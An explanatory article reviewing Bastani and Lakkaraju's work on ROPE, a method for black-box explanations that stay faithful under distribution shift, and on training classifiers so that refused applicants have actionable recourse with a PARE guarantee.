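# Osbert Bastani and Himabindu Lakkaraju on robust explanations and actionable recourse

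## Explanations of black-box models and recourse against their decisions

Osbert Bastani, a computer scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, and Himabindu Lakkaraju of Harvard University have written a short series of papers about machine-learning models that help to decide who gets a loan, parole or release before trial. They study what people can safely learn from such a model's decisions, and do about them, when they cannot follow how the model works. Two of the papers propose new methods. *Robust and Stable Black Box Explanations* (Lakkaraju, Arsov and Bastani, 2020) introduces ROPE, a method meant to build explanations that stay accurate when the population changes. Lakkaraju and Bastani wrote it with Nino Arsov, then at the Macedonian Academy of Arts and Sciences, and it appeared at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) in 2020. *Learning Models for Actionable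 Recourse* (Ross, Lakkaraju and Bastani, 2020) turns from explaining models to training them. It aims for a model under which most people who are refused can do something realistic to reverse the decision, and it supports this aim with a statistical guarantee called PARE. Alexis Ross began that work at Harvard. The three posted the paper in November 2020 and presented it at NeurIPS, another of the field's main conferences, in 2021.

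### A refused loan and its explanation

Suppose a bank uses a model to decide on loans, and the model turns down a woman who earns £30,000 a year. The model takes in a list of facts about her, called features, such as her income, debts, payment history, age and perhaps her postcode. It combines them into a score and approves the loan if the score passes a threshold. If the model were a short sum with a published weight for each feature, she could work out where she fell short.

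A *black-box model* is a predictive model whose inner workings its users cannot see or cannot follow. The most accurate models are usually hard to follow. Deep neural networks and random forests (large collections of decision trees) typically predict better than simpler models, as Lakkaraju and colleagues note. Companies also often keep their models secret. Even a small network that predicts a student's grades from three facts can contain hundreds of adjustable weights, and reading them one by one would not help the student understand the prediction.

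A *post hoc explanation* is a simpler model or summary, made after training, that describes how a black-box model behaves. LIME, the method of Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, explains one prediction at a time. To explain the woman's refusal, LIME generates many altered copies of her application, records the black box's answer to each, and gives the most weight to the copies closest to the original. It then fits a simple model $g$ to those answers by minimising

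$$\mathcal{L}(f, g, \pi_x) + \Omega(g),$$

where the first term measures how badly $g$ imitates the black box $f$ in the neighbourhood $\pi_x$ of her application, and the second penalises complexity. What comes out is a short list of features with weights, say low income against her and a clean payment record in her favour.

Such lists can expose a bad model. Ribeiro and colleagues examined a classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism" with 94% accuracy on posts not used in training. LIME showed that the classifier relied on words like "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those belonged to the atheism class.

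SHAP, by Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, also explains single predictions. It starts from the model's average output and divides the gap between that average and the woman's own score among her features:

$$f(x) = \phi_0 + \phi_1 + \dots + \phi_M.$$

Here $\phi_0$ is the average and each other $\phi_i$ is one feature's share. Income's share may depend on which features were counted before it, so SHAP averages over every possible order. The resulting shares are Shapley values, which game theorists use to divide a coalition's winnings among its members. Lundberg and Lee proved that this is the only additive division that meets three conditions: the shares add up to the model's actual output, an absent feature gets nothing, and a feature's share never falls when the model changes so that the feature contributes more.

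A regulator deciding whether the bank may use the model needs a description of the whole model. *Faithful and Customizable Explanations of Black Box Models* (Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues, 2019) introduces MUSE, a method for producing such a description as a *decision set*, an unordered list of if-then rules. One rule for the bank might be "if income is below £35,000 and debts exceed £5,000, refuse". The rules have two levels: an outer condition picks out a group of applicants, such as those with an earlier default, and inner rules describe how the model treats people within that group. MUSE searches for a small number of short rules that still reproduce the black box's answers.

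*Fidelity* is the share of inputs on which an explanation gives the same answer as the model it explains. If the rules and the bank's model agree on 95 of every 100 applications, fidelity is 95%. An explanation can have high fidelity even if the model itself is terrible, because fidelity measures only agreement with the model. It also depends on whose applications are counted. A *distribution shift* is a difference between the population used to build a model or explanation and the one it is later applied to, as when the bank expands into a poorer region or starts lending to students. Many faults that people hope to catch by reading explanations involve such shifts. Lakkaraju and colleagues mention a known medical case in which a model linked asthma with a low risk of dying from pneumonia, a relationship that may not hold if the data change.

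### Recourse in a finished model

The woman still cannot work out from a list of weights how much more she would have to earn. In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) proposed counterfactual explanations, which supply that number. In their example, a bank refused an applicant a loan at an income of £30,000 and would have approved the same person at £45,000.

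To find one, they turned the usual training procedure around. Training adjusts a model's weights to fit the data. Their search holds the weights fixed and adjusts the application $x$ until it reaches a nearby $x'$ with the desired output $y'$:

$$\min_{x'} \max_{\lambda}\; \lambda\,(f(x') - y')^2 + d(x, x').$$

The first term penalises missing the desired output, the second penalises the size of the change, and raising $\lambda$ in steps forces the search to reach that output. For the distance $d$, they recommended adding up the changes in all features, each divided by a measure of how much that feature normally varies. This favours solutions that change only a few features.

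The closest counterfactual may still be useless to the person who receives it. In one experiment, Wachter and colleagues trained a network to predict law students' first-year grades from race, earlier grades and an entrance exam. For both of the Black students among their five examples, the closest counterfactual that gave an average predicted grade raised the exam score and changed the student's race to white. They read this as evidence that the prediction depended on race, which would help a student contest it but not decide what to do next. They recognized this problem and suggested offering several varied counterfactuals, in the hope that the person could achieve one of them.

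Ustun, Spangher and Liu (2018), in *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification*, built the restriction into the search. *Recourse*, in the sense that the later papers share, is a permitted change to a person's features that would turn the model's refusal into approval. An *actionable feature* is one that the designers of a recourse method treat as something the person can change. Income qualifies and age does not; some features move only one way, since a person can gain a doctorate but cannot lose one. The *allowed changes*, written $\Delta$, are the set of changes to an input that a method takes into account. For a linear model, one that adds up weighted features, they solve

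$$\min_{\delta \in \Delta}\ \mathrm{cost}(\delta; x) \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x + \delta) = \text{approve}.$$

They solve this with an integer-programming solver, a standard tool for choosing the best of many discrete options. In their experiments, it took at most a tenth of a second to return either the least burdensome recourse or a proof that none existed.

The proof is the main advance over a search like Wachter's, which can stop at a poor solution and miss a better one, so its failure to find a solution doesn't prove that none exists. Ustun and colleagues seem mistaken in their criticism that Wachter's method considers only changes observed between people in the training data, since the formula above contains no such limit. Their other criticism, that the method may propose changing something immutable, is fair, as the law-school results show.

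Their credit experiments also showed how easily recourse can disappear without anyone intending it. They trained nine versions of a model on records of 30,000 credit-card customers, varying only how strongly training discouraged the use of many features. Test error barely changed. Under the lightest penalty, everyone the model refused had recourse, and the median person had to shift some feature by at least 20 percentiles of the population. Under heavier penalties some people had no recourse, and under the heaviest the median person who still had it needed a shift of at least 39 percentiles. They traced the missing recourse to one feature, whether the customer had *ever* defaulted on a loan, which no later good behaviour can change. Recording only recent defaults would have restored recourse.

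In a second experiment on a different credit dataset, they left everyone under 35 out of the training data, much as lenders' records underrepresent young borrowers. The median young adult then had to shift some feature by at least 66 percentiles, compared with 14 under a model trained on all ages. So distribution shift can damage recourse as well as explanations.

This kind of search works on an already trained model. If the woman was refused because of a default ten years ago, even the best algorithm can only prove that she has no recourse. Ross and colleagues start from this limitation, noting that Wachter's search does not ensure that recourse exists, and that Ustun's is guaranteed to find it where it exists only for linear models. The remaining options all involve changing the model. A lender could do this by hand, replacing one feature with another after an audit, as Ustun and colleagues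 suggest. Ross and colleagues instead include recourse in the training objective.

### Adversarial training

The technique they adapt for this purpose, which ROPE also uses, comes from research on fooling image classifiers. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, studied adversarial examples, which are inputs that a model gets wrong even though they differ only slightly from ones it classifies correctly. They also found a fast way to generate these inputs, which made it practical to use them in training. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, later applied the idea to ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs.

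*Adversarial training* means training a model on inputs altered, within a set limit, to raise its error most. Each round has two steps. The first looks for the worst alteration $\delta$ of a training example among the allowed changes $\Delta$; the second adjusts the model's parameters $\theta$ to reduce the error on that altered example. In symbols, with $\ell$ for the error and $y$ for the correct answer,

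$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}\left[\max_{\delta \in \Delta} \ell(f_\theta(x + \delta), y)\right].$$

A student who practises only on the hardest variants of each exam question is doing something similar.

The link with recourse is close. Wachter and colleagues had already remarked that the smallest change that flips a classifier's answer is "a counterfactual by a different name". Such a flip is a defect in an image classifier, because a few altered pixels do not turn a cat into a dog, but a refused applicant wants one if she can bring it about. Ross and colleagues therefore train their model so that helpful flips exist. ROPE keeps the original defensive purpose but applies it to the explanation, which should still match the black box even on the altered inputs where a mismatch is most likely.

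### Perfect fidelity with the wrong feature

A small example from Lakkaraju and colleagues shows why an explanation should need that protection. Suppose two features, $x_1$ and $x_2$, always have equal values in the available data. The black box uses only $x_2$ and approves when $x_2 \geq 0$. The explanation mentions only $x_1$ and predicts approval when $x_1 \geq 0$. The two rules agree on every case in the data, so fidelity is 100%, but the explanation names a feature that the model ignores.

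At the bank, $x_1$ might be the woman's income and $x_2$ a rating of her postcode, both measured from the cut-off for approval. If the two numbers are equal for everyone in the bank's home region, "the bank lends to people with enough income" is a perfectly faithful explanation there of a model that lends by postcode. No test on applicants from that region could reveal the error, because none of them has a high income and a badly rated address. If the bank expands to a region where the two are unrelated and each is above the cut-off half of the time, the explanation matches the model in only half of all cases there, no better than chance. Even without the expansion, the woman could follow the explanation, raise her income without moving, and be refused again. Exact equality is an extreme case, but real features often overlap enough for one to stand in for another, as a postcode can for race.

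*How do I fool you?* (Lakkaraju and Bastani, 2020), an earlier study first posted in November 2019, motivated the ICML paper and tested whether such explanations sway people who know the field. Lakkaraju and Bastani recruited 47 law students, 41 of whom took part in the main trust test, about ten per condition. The students were asked whether they would trust a model for bail decisions enough to deploy it. Of those who saw the model's real rules, which used race and gender, 9.1% said yes, compared with 88% of those who saw an explanation that had 98.2% fidelity but omitted both features. In groups this small, one answer changes the result by about ten percentage points, so the exact figures deserve little weight, but one or two answers could not account for the gap.

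More recently, Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2026) reported similar evidence in *When AI Persuades* for explanations that language models write. In their experiment with 205 participants, people trusted wrong answers with misleading explanations almost as much as correct answers with honest ones.

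## Explanations built to hold when the data change

In the equal-features example, ordinary fitting provides no basis for choosing between the postcode rating and income, because both rules match the black box on every available case. With ROPE, Lakkaraju and colleagues also require the explanation to match the black box on populations that differ somewhat from the one at hand.

### The worst case over many populations

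Write $f$ for the black box and $g$ for the explanation. A shifted population, in their definition, is the original one with the same change $\delta$ added to every person. ROPE looks for the explanation whose error is smallest on the worst of these populations:

$$\min_{g}\ \max_{\delta \in \Delta}\ \mathbb{E}_{x}\left[\ell\big(g(x+\delta),\, f(x+\delta)\big)\right].$$

The loss $\ell$ measures how far the explanation's answer differs from the black box's, and $\mathbb{E}_x$ averages this over people. Fitting the explanation doesn't require data on who later repaid a loan, since the explanation only has to imitate the black box.

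The choice of $\Delta$ rests on a guess about users: people who read an explanation often want to know what happens when a handful of features change. Lakkaraju and colleagues would therefore like to allow changes to at most $s_0$ features, each by at most $\delta_{\max}$. That set is awkward to search, so they limit the total amount of change instead of the number of changed features:

$$\Delta = \Big\{\delta : \sum_i |\delta_i| \le s_0,\ \ |\delta_i| \le \delta_{\max}\Big\}.$$

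With $s_0 = 2$ and $\delta_{\max} = 1$, this allows two features to move by 1 each, or ten features by 0.2 each. They call the replacement a heuristic. They also say that it contains every change in the set they started from, which is true only if $\delta_{\max}$ is at most 1. (With $s_0 = 1$ and $\delta_{\max} = 2$, moving one feature by 2 satisfies the original description but breaks the limit on the sum.)

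Finding the single worst shift for a whole population can still be intractable. Their Lemma 3.5 replaces it with an upper bound, in which each data point moves separately to wherever the mismatch is worst for that point:

$$\max_{\delta \in \Delta} \mathbb{E}_x\left[\ell(g(x+\delta), f(x+\delta))\right] \ \le\ \mathbb{E}_x\left[\max_{\delta \in \Delta} \ell(g(x+\delta), f(x+\delta))\right].$$

The right-hand side has the form of adversarial training, with the black box's answer in place of the correct label.

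The gap between the two sides of the bound can be large. In the equal-features example, suppose $x_1 = x_2$ follows a standard normal distribution and $s_0 = \delta_{\max} = 1$. The black box uses $x_2$ and the explanation uses $x_1$. The worst single shift, $(0.5, -0.5)$, raises everyone's $x_1$ by half a unit and lowers everyone's $x_2$ by half a unit. The two rules then disagree about everyone who started between $-0.5$ and $0.5$, or 38.3% of people. If each person can move separately, changing one feature is enough to create a disagreement for anyone within one unit of the cut-off, and the figure rises to 68.3%. An explanation that uses $x_2$ has zero error on both measures, so minimizing the bound still leads to the right feature here, even though the bound overstates the worst-case error of using $x_1$.

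An advantage of the looser bound is that it lets people move separately, so it covers populations in which the two features are no longer perfectly correlated. Those are the populations that matter when the bank expands. The single shift keeps the correlation perfect, because afterwards $x_1$ equals $x_2$ plus one for everybody.

Proposition 3.6 turns this into a guarantee about changes to single features. It assumes that the outputs are numerical scores and that the right-hand side of the lemma, with absolute difference as the loss, is at most $\epsilon$. If one feature changes by an allowed amount, the change in the explanation's score differs from the change in the black box's score by at most $2\epsilon$, on average over people. This follows because the two scores differ by at most $\epsilon$ on average both before and after the change. The guarantee weakens as $\epsilon$ grows.

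### Searching for the worst change

If the explanation is a linear model, ROPE uses adversarial training. To find the worst change for a data point, the algorithm computes the slope of the loss in every feature and pretends that the loss is a straight line with that slope. With $\theta$ for the explanation's weights and $J(\theta; x)$ for its loss at $x$, the worst change is then approximately

$$\delta^{*} = \arg\max_{\delta \in \Delta}\ \nabla_x J(\theta; x)^{\top}\delta.$$

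This is a linear program, a problem with a linear objective and linear constraints, which standard software solves quickly. For this $\Delta$, one can also solve it by hand, moving the feature with the steepest slope by $\delta_{\max}$, then the next steepest, until the budget $s_0$ runs out. The linear approximation is reasonable for small changes, but it may not find the worst change when the loss is nonlinear.

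A more awkward problem is that the loss at $x$ contains the black box's output $f(x)$, so the slope of the loss depends on the slope of $f$, which someone who can only query the black box doesn't have. Lakkaraju and colleagues do not say how they obtained it. For the tree-based models in their experiments, the slope of $f$ is zero almost everywhere, because a tree's output changes in jumps. Perhaps they held the black box's output fixed while computing the slope of the loss. That would work in the equal-features example, where the search would move $x_1$ and expose the mismatch. But in general the search would never move a feature that the explanation ignores, even if the black box relies on it.

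For decision sets, which have no continuous weights to adjust, ROPE instead draws random changes from $\Delta$ and treats the worst of the sample as the worst overall. This becomes less reliable as the number of features grows. ROPE then looks for a limited number of rules that cover many people and rarely disagree with the black box. A rule counts as wrong for a person if she meets its condition and the black box disagrees with the rule on *any* of her altered copies.

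The rule's condition is checked only against the unaltered person. Lakkaraju and colleagues chose this shortcut because it makes the objective submodular, meaning that each added rule helps less the more rules there already are. But it penalises accurate rules near a cut-off. If the bank approves everyone above £35,000, the rule "if income is at least £35,000, approve" counts as wrong for someone on £35,500 whenever one of her altered copies has an income below £35,000, even though the rule would no longer apply to that copy.

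A local search then picks the explanation by starting from some set of rules and improving it through small changes. They cite a guarantee that the result will score at least roughly a quarter of the best possible value. The guarantee requires an objective that is never negative, so they first add a large constant. Since the total is then mostly constant, a set of rules could score a quarter of the best value and still be poor.

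### Tests on bail, school and health records

The main experiments used three datasets, each divided by location. The first covers 31,000 defendants released on bail by courts in two US states, the second about 19,000 students in two school districts, and the third about 22,000 patients in two Californian counties. The models predicted new crimes, on-time graduation and diabetes. Lakkaraju and colleagues built each explanation using data from one randomly chosen state, district or county, then measured its fidelity there and in the other one.

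They compared ROPE with LIME, SHAP and MUSE. To make LIME and SHAP describe a whole model, they selected a few representative cases and applied each case's explanation to the people closest to it. Some versions of ROPE used one model for everybody, while others divided people into clusters and fitted a model to each. These models were either decision sets or logistic regressions, which turn a weighted sum of features into a probability. The table gives fidelity before and after the shift for explanations of a five-layer neural network.

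| Explanation | Bail | School | Health |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.79 → 0.64 | 0.68 → 0.57 | 0.81 → 0.69 |
| SHAP | 0.76 → 0.66 | 0.67 → 0.59 | 0.83 → 0.68 |
| MUSE | 0.75 → 0.59 | 0.66 → 0.51 | 0.79 → 0.61 |
| ROPE, one logistic regression | 0.61 → 0.59 | 0.57 → 0.57 | 0.70 → 0.68 |
| ROPE, one decision set | 0.64 → 0.61 | 0.65 → 0.63 | 0.73 → 0.69 |
| ROPE, several logistic regressions | 0.79 → 0.74 | 0.70 → 0.69 | 0.82 → 0.76 |
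| ROPE, several decision sets | 0.82 → 0.77 | 0.73 → 0.71 | 0.84 → 0.78 |

Fidelity fell by 0–7% of its starting value with ROPE, 12–19% with LIME and SHAP, and 21–23% with MUSE. ROPE also lost less fidelity than the other methods when explaining boosted trees, random forests and support vector machines (1–4%, compared with 11–25%).

Lakkaraju and colleagues conclude that ROPE gains robustness without sacrificing fidelity on the original data, and that it "strictly outperforms" the alternatives. This is nearly right for the versions of ROPE that use several models. On the original data, these versions matched or beat every baseline across all four kinds of black box, except that the version with several logistic regressions reached 0.82 on the health data while SHAP reached 0.83. After the shift, they beat every baseline in every case.

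The single-model versions don't support the claim. On the bail data, the single logistic regression's fidelity fell only from 0.61 to 0.59, but LIME's was still 0.64 after a much larger fall. Always giving the black box's more common answer would yield a fidelity of at least 0.5, since there are only two answers. An explanation that starts near that level has little fidelity to lose, so the percentage drop, which the researchers use to measure robustness, makes it look more robust than it is. The single decision set did better, overtaking MUSE on all three datasets after the shift, although it began 11 points behind on the bail data.

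The comparison also lacks a control. ROPE's best versions differ from LIME and SHAP both in their adversarial training and in fitting each model to a whole cluster of people, but the researchers did not test a version that fits the same clusters without adversarial training. Such a version would be trained only to fit the original data, so it should do at least as well there as ROPE. The clusters therefore probably explain ROPE's high starting fidelity. It is unclear how much of the protection after the shift comes from adversarial training. The researchers also do not report the values of $s_0$ and $\delta_{\max}$ they used, or how many random changes they drew for the decision sets.

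These results also show that the $2\epsilon$ bound is weak in practice. Since the allowed changes include no change at all, $\epsilon$ is at least the error on the original data. The best explanation of the bail network differed from it on 18% of cases, so for yes-or-no answers coded as 1 and 0, the bound is at least 0.36.

To vary the shift directly, Lakkaraju and colleagues generated 5,000 synthetic data points with two to ten features and random labels, trained a network on them, and then changed the features' correlations, means or variances. Averaged over 100 runs, ROPE's fidelity fell by less than 10% when correlations changed. MUSE's fell the most, followed closely by LIME's and SHAP's. When means or variances changed, LIME and SHAP came closer to ROPE. The description of how the correlations were set must be slightly incomplete, because it has one common correlation for all pairs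 of features drawn from between −1 and 1, and ten features cannot share a pairwise correlation below −1/9.

Another experiment bears more directly on the problem of the wrong feature. The "black box" was itself a readable model trained on one subgroup, and each method tried to reconstruct it using data from the other. On the bail data, when the hidden model was a logistic regression, the distance between its weights and the explanation's was 2.69 for ROPE with one model, 4.28 for SHAP and 4.37 for LIME (zero would be a perfect match). When the hidden model was a decision set, ROPE with several sets recovered 6.25 rules on a weighted count, and MUSE recovered 4.39. The rule comparison is more convincing because part of LIME's distance in the first comparison may come from a difference in units. LIME's weights usually describe the slope of a predicted probability, which is at most a quarter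 of the corresponding logistic weight.

The last test measured *stability*, or how little an explanation changes when its input data change slightly. The researchers added a little random noise to synthetic data, built a second explanation of the same black box and compared it with the first. The two explanations were 18–21% more similar with ROPE than with the other methods. The researchers report only these percentages, so it is hard to judge whether any method was stable enough to rely on.

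### Reception and later work

Ross and colleagues soon reused ROPE's training scheme in work on recourse. *Towards Robust and Reliable Algorithmic Recourse* (Upadhyay, Joshi and Lakkaraju, 2021) applies the same worst-case objective to changes in the model's weights instead of changes in people's features, so that advice given to a rejected applicant still holds after the model is updated.

Researchers outside Lakkaraju's circle have cited ROPE more than they have tested it. Baniecki and Biecek (2023), in *Adversarial attacks and defenses in explainable artificial intelligence*, list it among the defences against manipulated explanations. They found few studies on defending explanations of whole models, and use ROPE as their example. They also describe an attack, which Lakkaraju helped to develop, in which a biased model detects the artificial inputs that LIME and SHAP generate and gives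 fair outputs only on those. ROPE also queries the black box with altered descriptions of people, some of which could not fit a real person, so a similar attack might fool it. Lakkaraju and colleagues left attacks on ROPE to future work.

Dhurandhar, Natesan Ramamurthy and colleagues make the most specific criticism of ROPE in *Locally Invariant Explanations* (NeurIPS 2023). They object that it considers only linear shifts, that adversarial training can be slow and sometimes unstable, and that the method seems to apply mainly to tabular data. The first objection fits ROPE's definition of a shifted population better than its training objective, which lets each point move separately. They support the second by citing general work on adversarial training, and they did not test ROPE themselves. The third fits the published experiments, none of which used images or text.

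Their alternative, LINEX, explains single predictions without adversarial training. It draws two or more random samples of altered inputs around the person and gives each sample its own set of feature weights, which must stay within a fixed limit. LINEX adjusts each set in turn so that the sum of all the sets fits that sample's data. They prove what the result will be with two samples and independent features. If the samples on their own would give income weights of +2 and +0.5, LINEX reports +0.5. If they would give +2 and −1, it reports zero. A feature whose effect changes direction nearby is therefore left out of the explanation, which is sensible if someone is going to act on that explanation.

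In 40 comparisons across five datasets of tables, images and text, LINEX did significantly better than competing methods in 21 and worse in 5. Its advantage was mostly in stability. On a small dataset of iris flowers, the average difference between the explanations of neighbouring flowers was 0.319 with LIME and 0.044 with LINEX. LINEX took about two and a half times as long as LIME. How it compares with ROPE remains unknown.

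Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) give some theoretical support to ROPE's basic idea in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*. They study what a person learns about a model from an explanation of one prediction. They start with all the models she considers possible that make this prediction, then keep only those that would also produce the same explanation. The explanation is informative if the remaining class is less complex than the original one, by a standard measure of how flexibly a class of functions can fit random data. Many popular methods fail this test for complex models. For example, a person learns almost nothing about a function from its slope at one point if the function may bend arbitrarily a short distance away.

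Such explanations can become informative if the model is known to be simple, or if someone guarantees that the explanation holds throughout a neighbourhood of the point. ROPE trains explanations to agree with the model in such neighbourhoods, but it doesn't guarantee agreement, because it minimises an estimated average and its approximate search may miss the worst mismatch. ROPE also explains whole models, while the theorems concern single predictions. Unless the model is known to be simple or the explanation is guaranteed to hold nearby, Günther and colleagues consider current explanations of single predictions meaningless, and they doubt that these could satisfy the right to an explanation in the EU's AI Act.

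Recent experiments confirm that the original problem persists. In *Faithful to What?* (2025), a linear model imitated a neural network trained on Californian house prices from the middle 80% of the income distribution. Its fidelity score held up for the richest tenth but fell to 0.289 for the poorest. *Geometry-Adaptive Explainer for Faithful Dictionary-Based Interpretability under Distribution Shift* (2026) studies tools that describe a language model's internal activity as a combination of learned features. In two small language models, these descriptions became less faithful as the text moved further from the original data, and changes of subject reduced faithfulness more than changes over time. *φ-Table* (2025) repeats a warning from earlier studies that robust training can make explanations less sensitive without keeping them faithful, which fairly describes ROPE's single logistic regression.

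Lakkaraju continues to study after-the-fact explanations but remains critical of them. In the podcast interview *AI for High-Stakes Decision Making with Hima Lakkaraju*, she and Charrington discussed how methods like LIME and SHAP can be unreliable and how attackers can exploit them. "If a model is a black box, it's not explaining itself," she says in *Community Perspective*, a Schmidt Sciences profile that describes her project on evaluating the explanations that large language models give.

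Her later work on shifting data also starts from a different place. Meyer, Ley and colleagues (2023), in *On Minimizing the Impact of Dataset Shifts on Actionable Explanations*, with Lakkaraju as a co-author, consider a bank that tells an applicant her low salary was the main reason for refusal. She raises her salary, but meanwhile the bank retrains its model on newer data, and now her credit score matters most. ROPE holds the black box fixed and cannot prevent this. Meyer and colleagues change how the bank trains the model. Under simplifying assumptions, they prove that the model's weights move by at most

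$$\sqrt{\frac{L \cdot d}{\gamma}} + C,$$

where $d$ is the distance between the old and new data, $L$ measures how sharply the first model reacts to its inputs, $\gamma$ is the strength of a training penalty on large weights, and $C$ is a small constant. Smaller movements in the weights in turn limit how far the explanations can move. Their experiments with health, credit and income data found that standard training produced unstable explanations, and that a stronger penalty and smoother networks made them more stable at similar accuracy.

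## Training a model so that people it refuses can change the outcome

Meyer and colleagues change a bank's training procedure to keep its explanations steady, while Ross and colleagues change it to give more refused applicants a way to win approval. They first train the model to respond to changes that applicants could make. Then they use separate data to choose an approval threshold at which all but a small, stated share of people are either approved or able to gain approval.

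### The training objective

Let $s_\theta(x)$ be the model's score for an applicant $x$, between 0 and 1, and suppose the bank approves anyone whose score reaches a threshold $t$. Ordinary training minimises the error $\ell$ between the score and the correct answer $y$, which is 1 for a borrower who repaid and 0 for one who did not. Ross and colleagues add a term:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}\left[\ell(s_\theta(x), y) + \lambda \cdot \min_{\delta \in \Delta} \ell(s_\theta(x+\delta), 1)\right].$$

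The added term measures how far short of a perfect score the applicant still falls after the allowed change that brings her closest to approval. The number $\lambda$ sets the term's weight, and $\lambda = 0$ gives ordinary training. Adversarial training would use a maximum in this term instead of a minimum, and the correct answer $y$ instead of 1.

Ross and colleagues use the same one-step linear approximation as ROPE to find the most helpful change quickly. They can easily get the slope of the score because they are training the model themselves.

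Suppose the score depends on weekly working hours and education, both measured in standard deviations from the average:

$$s(x) = \sigma(0.8 \cdot \text{hours} + 0.6 \cdot \text{education} - 1.5),$$

where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns any number into a score between 0 and 1. An average applicant has 0 for both features and scores 0.18. If each feature may rise by at most 0.75, her best score is $\sigma(-0.45)$, or 0.39. With a threshold of 0.5 she has no recourse.

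The bank could lower the threshold to 0.35. It would still refuse her at first, but she could then get approved. Alternatively, the bank could keep the threshold at 0.5 and train the model with the added term, which might raise the weights to 1.3 and 1.0. Her starting score would remain 0.18, but the highest score she could reach would rise to 0.56.

Training can also shrink the added term by raising the constant, $-1.5$, which increases everyone's score whether or not they change anything. The added term doesn't distinguish between a model that responds more to effort and one that is more lenient, so only the ordinary error term limits leniency.

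The added term also covers borrowers who defaulted. For them, the objective favours a low score as they are and a high score if they work longer hours, although the data contain no evidence that they would then have repaid.

### Choosing a threshold that meets PARE

PARE, short for "Probably Approximately has REcourse", has two parts. A model *approximately has recourse* if a randomly drawn person can reach approval with probability at least $1-\epsilon$:

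$$P_x\big[\text{some } \delta \in \Delta \text{ gives } s_\theta(x+\delta) \ge t\big] \ \ge\ 1-\epsilon.$$

With $\epsilon = 0.05$, at least 95% of people must have an allowed change that gets them approved. Making no change counts as an allowed change, so the 95% includes everyone the model already approves. The "probably" is needed because the bank sets $t$ using a limited sample of held-out people, who may by chance be unrepresentative. PARE requires that, with probability at least $1-\alpha$ over the possible samples, the procedure produces a model that approximately has recourse.

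Ross and colleagues point out that a threshold of zero satisfies PARE, because it approves everyone. To find the highest threshold that still satisfies PARE, they adapt a method from *PAC Confidence Sets for Deep Neural Networks via Calibrated Prediction* (Park, Matni and colleagues, 2020), which Bastani co-wrote. PAC stands for "probably approximately correct", a standard kind of guarantee in learning theory. The original method outputs a set of possible labels for an input, such as the objects a photograph might show, and guarantees that the set contains the true label for most inputs.

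For recourse, the procedure goes as follows:

1. Run a recourse search for each of the $n$ held-out people and apply the change it finds.
2. Treat "approve" as the true label of every altered person, and compute the model's score for each.
3. Choose the highest threshold at which no more than $k$ of them miss approval.

The permitted number of misses, $k$, is the largest that satisfies

$$\sum_{i=0}^{k} \binom{n}{i}\, \epsilon^{i} (1-\epsilon)^{n-i} < \alpha.$$

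The sum is the probability of seeing $k$ or fewer misses among $n$ people if a share $\epsilon$ of the population would miss. If the true share were higher, so few misses would be even less likely. A threshold that leaves too many people without recourse therefore passes the test with probability below $\alpha$, even though the same data determine the threshold. This holds because raising a threshold can only add misses, so it's enough to check the threshold at which the population's miss rate reaches $\epsilon$.

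When both levels are 0.05, this formula allows 16 misses among 500 held-out people. That is 3.2% of the sample, which is below 5% because the data are limited. With 100 people, the formula allows only one miss.

PARE follows from the guarantee of Park and colleagues. "Approve" is in the set of possible labels exactly when the altered person's score reaches the threshold, so their guarantee also ensures that the changes work. If a change works, recourse exists. The result assumes that new applicants come from the same population as the held-out sample, so it no longer applies under the distribution shifts that ROPE was meant to handle.

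### Results on four datasets

Ross and colleagues tested the method on four datasets. Adult covers about 32,500 people from the 1994 US census, and the researchers used an income above 50,000 dollars as a proxy for the ability to repay a loan. Compas covers about 6,000 criminal defendants whom a commercial risk tool had rated as likely or unlikely to reoffend. Bail covers about 8,000 people with a high or low risk of reoffending, and German covers about 1,000 credit applicants.

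They trained small neural networks with $\lambda = 0$ and with $\lambda = 0.8$. They chose 0.8 from values up to 2 as the best compromise. Actionable features could change by at most 0.75 standard deviations. They averaged the results over three random splits of each dataset, with 500 people in each test set except the German one, which had 100.

In these main experiments, they set the threshold to maximise the F1 score rather than to meet PARE. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of approvals that are correct) and recall (the share of deserving people the model approves).

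In the table, the recourse rate among the refused is the share of refused people for whom a search found recourse. Gradient search is the slower method of Wachter and colleagues, and fast search is the one-step approximation used in training. Each cell shows the result of ordinary training first and recourse training second.

| Dataset | Accuracy | F1 | Recourse rate among the refused, gradient search | Recourse rate among the refused, fast search |
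|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 0.830 → 0.787 | 0.697 → 0.636 | 0.210 → 0.496 | 0.007 → 0.498 |
| Compas | 0.667 → 0.565 | 0.739 → 0.717 | 0.579 → 1.000 | 0.000 → 0.967 |
| Bail | 0.643 → 0.629 | 0.775 → 0.760 | 0.317 → 1.000 | 0.000 → 0.993 |
| German | 0.600 → 0.527 | 0.447 → 0.419 | 0.804 → 0.864 | 0.127 → 0.968 |

Recourse became more common on every dataset. The gains with fast search look larger mainly because that search works badly on ordinary models. With ordinary training on Compas, fast search found recourse for none of the people refused, while gradient search found it for 58%. Gradient search isn't exhaustive either, since fast search succeeded more often on the German models trained for recourse.

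A third search fits a LIME explanation to the model and then applies the method of Ustun and colleagues. It found recourse less often after the special training, and its rate on Adult fell from 0.220 to 0.053. Ross and colleagues suspect that the training makes the model less linear, and so harder for LIME to approximate.

In the abstract on the conference website, Ross and colleagues write that the method guarantees recourse "without sacrificing accuracy". The phrase is also in the paper's conclusion, but not in the PDF's abstract. Accuracy fell by 4.3 percentage points on Adult, 10.2 on Compas, 1.4 on Bail and 7.3 on German. Chance could explain the drop on Bail, and perhaps the one on German, where the test sets are small, but it is very unlikely to explain those on Adult and Compas. F1 fell by less than accuracy on Compas and German, but F1 does not count correct refusals and can stay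 high when a model approves nearly everyone.

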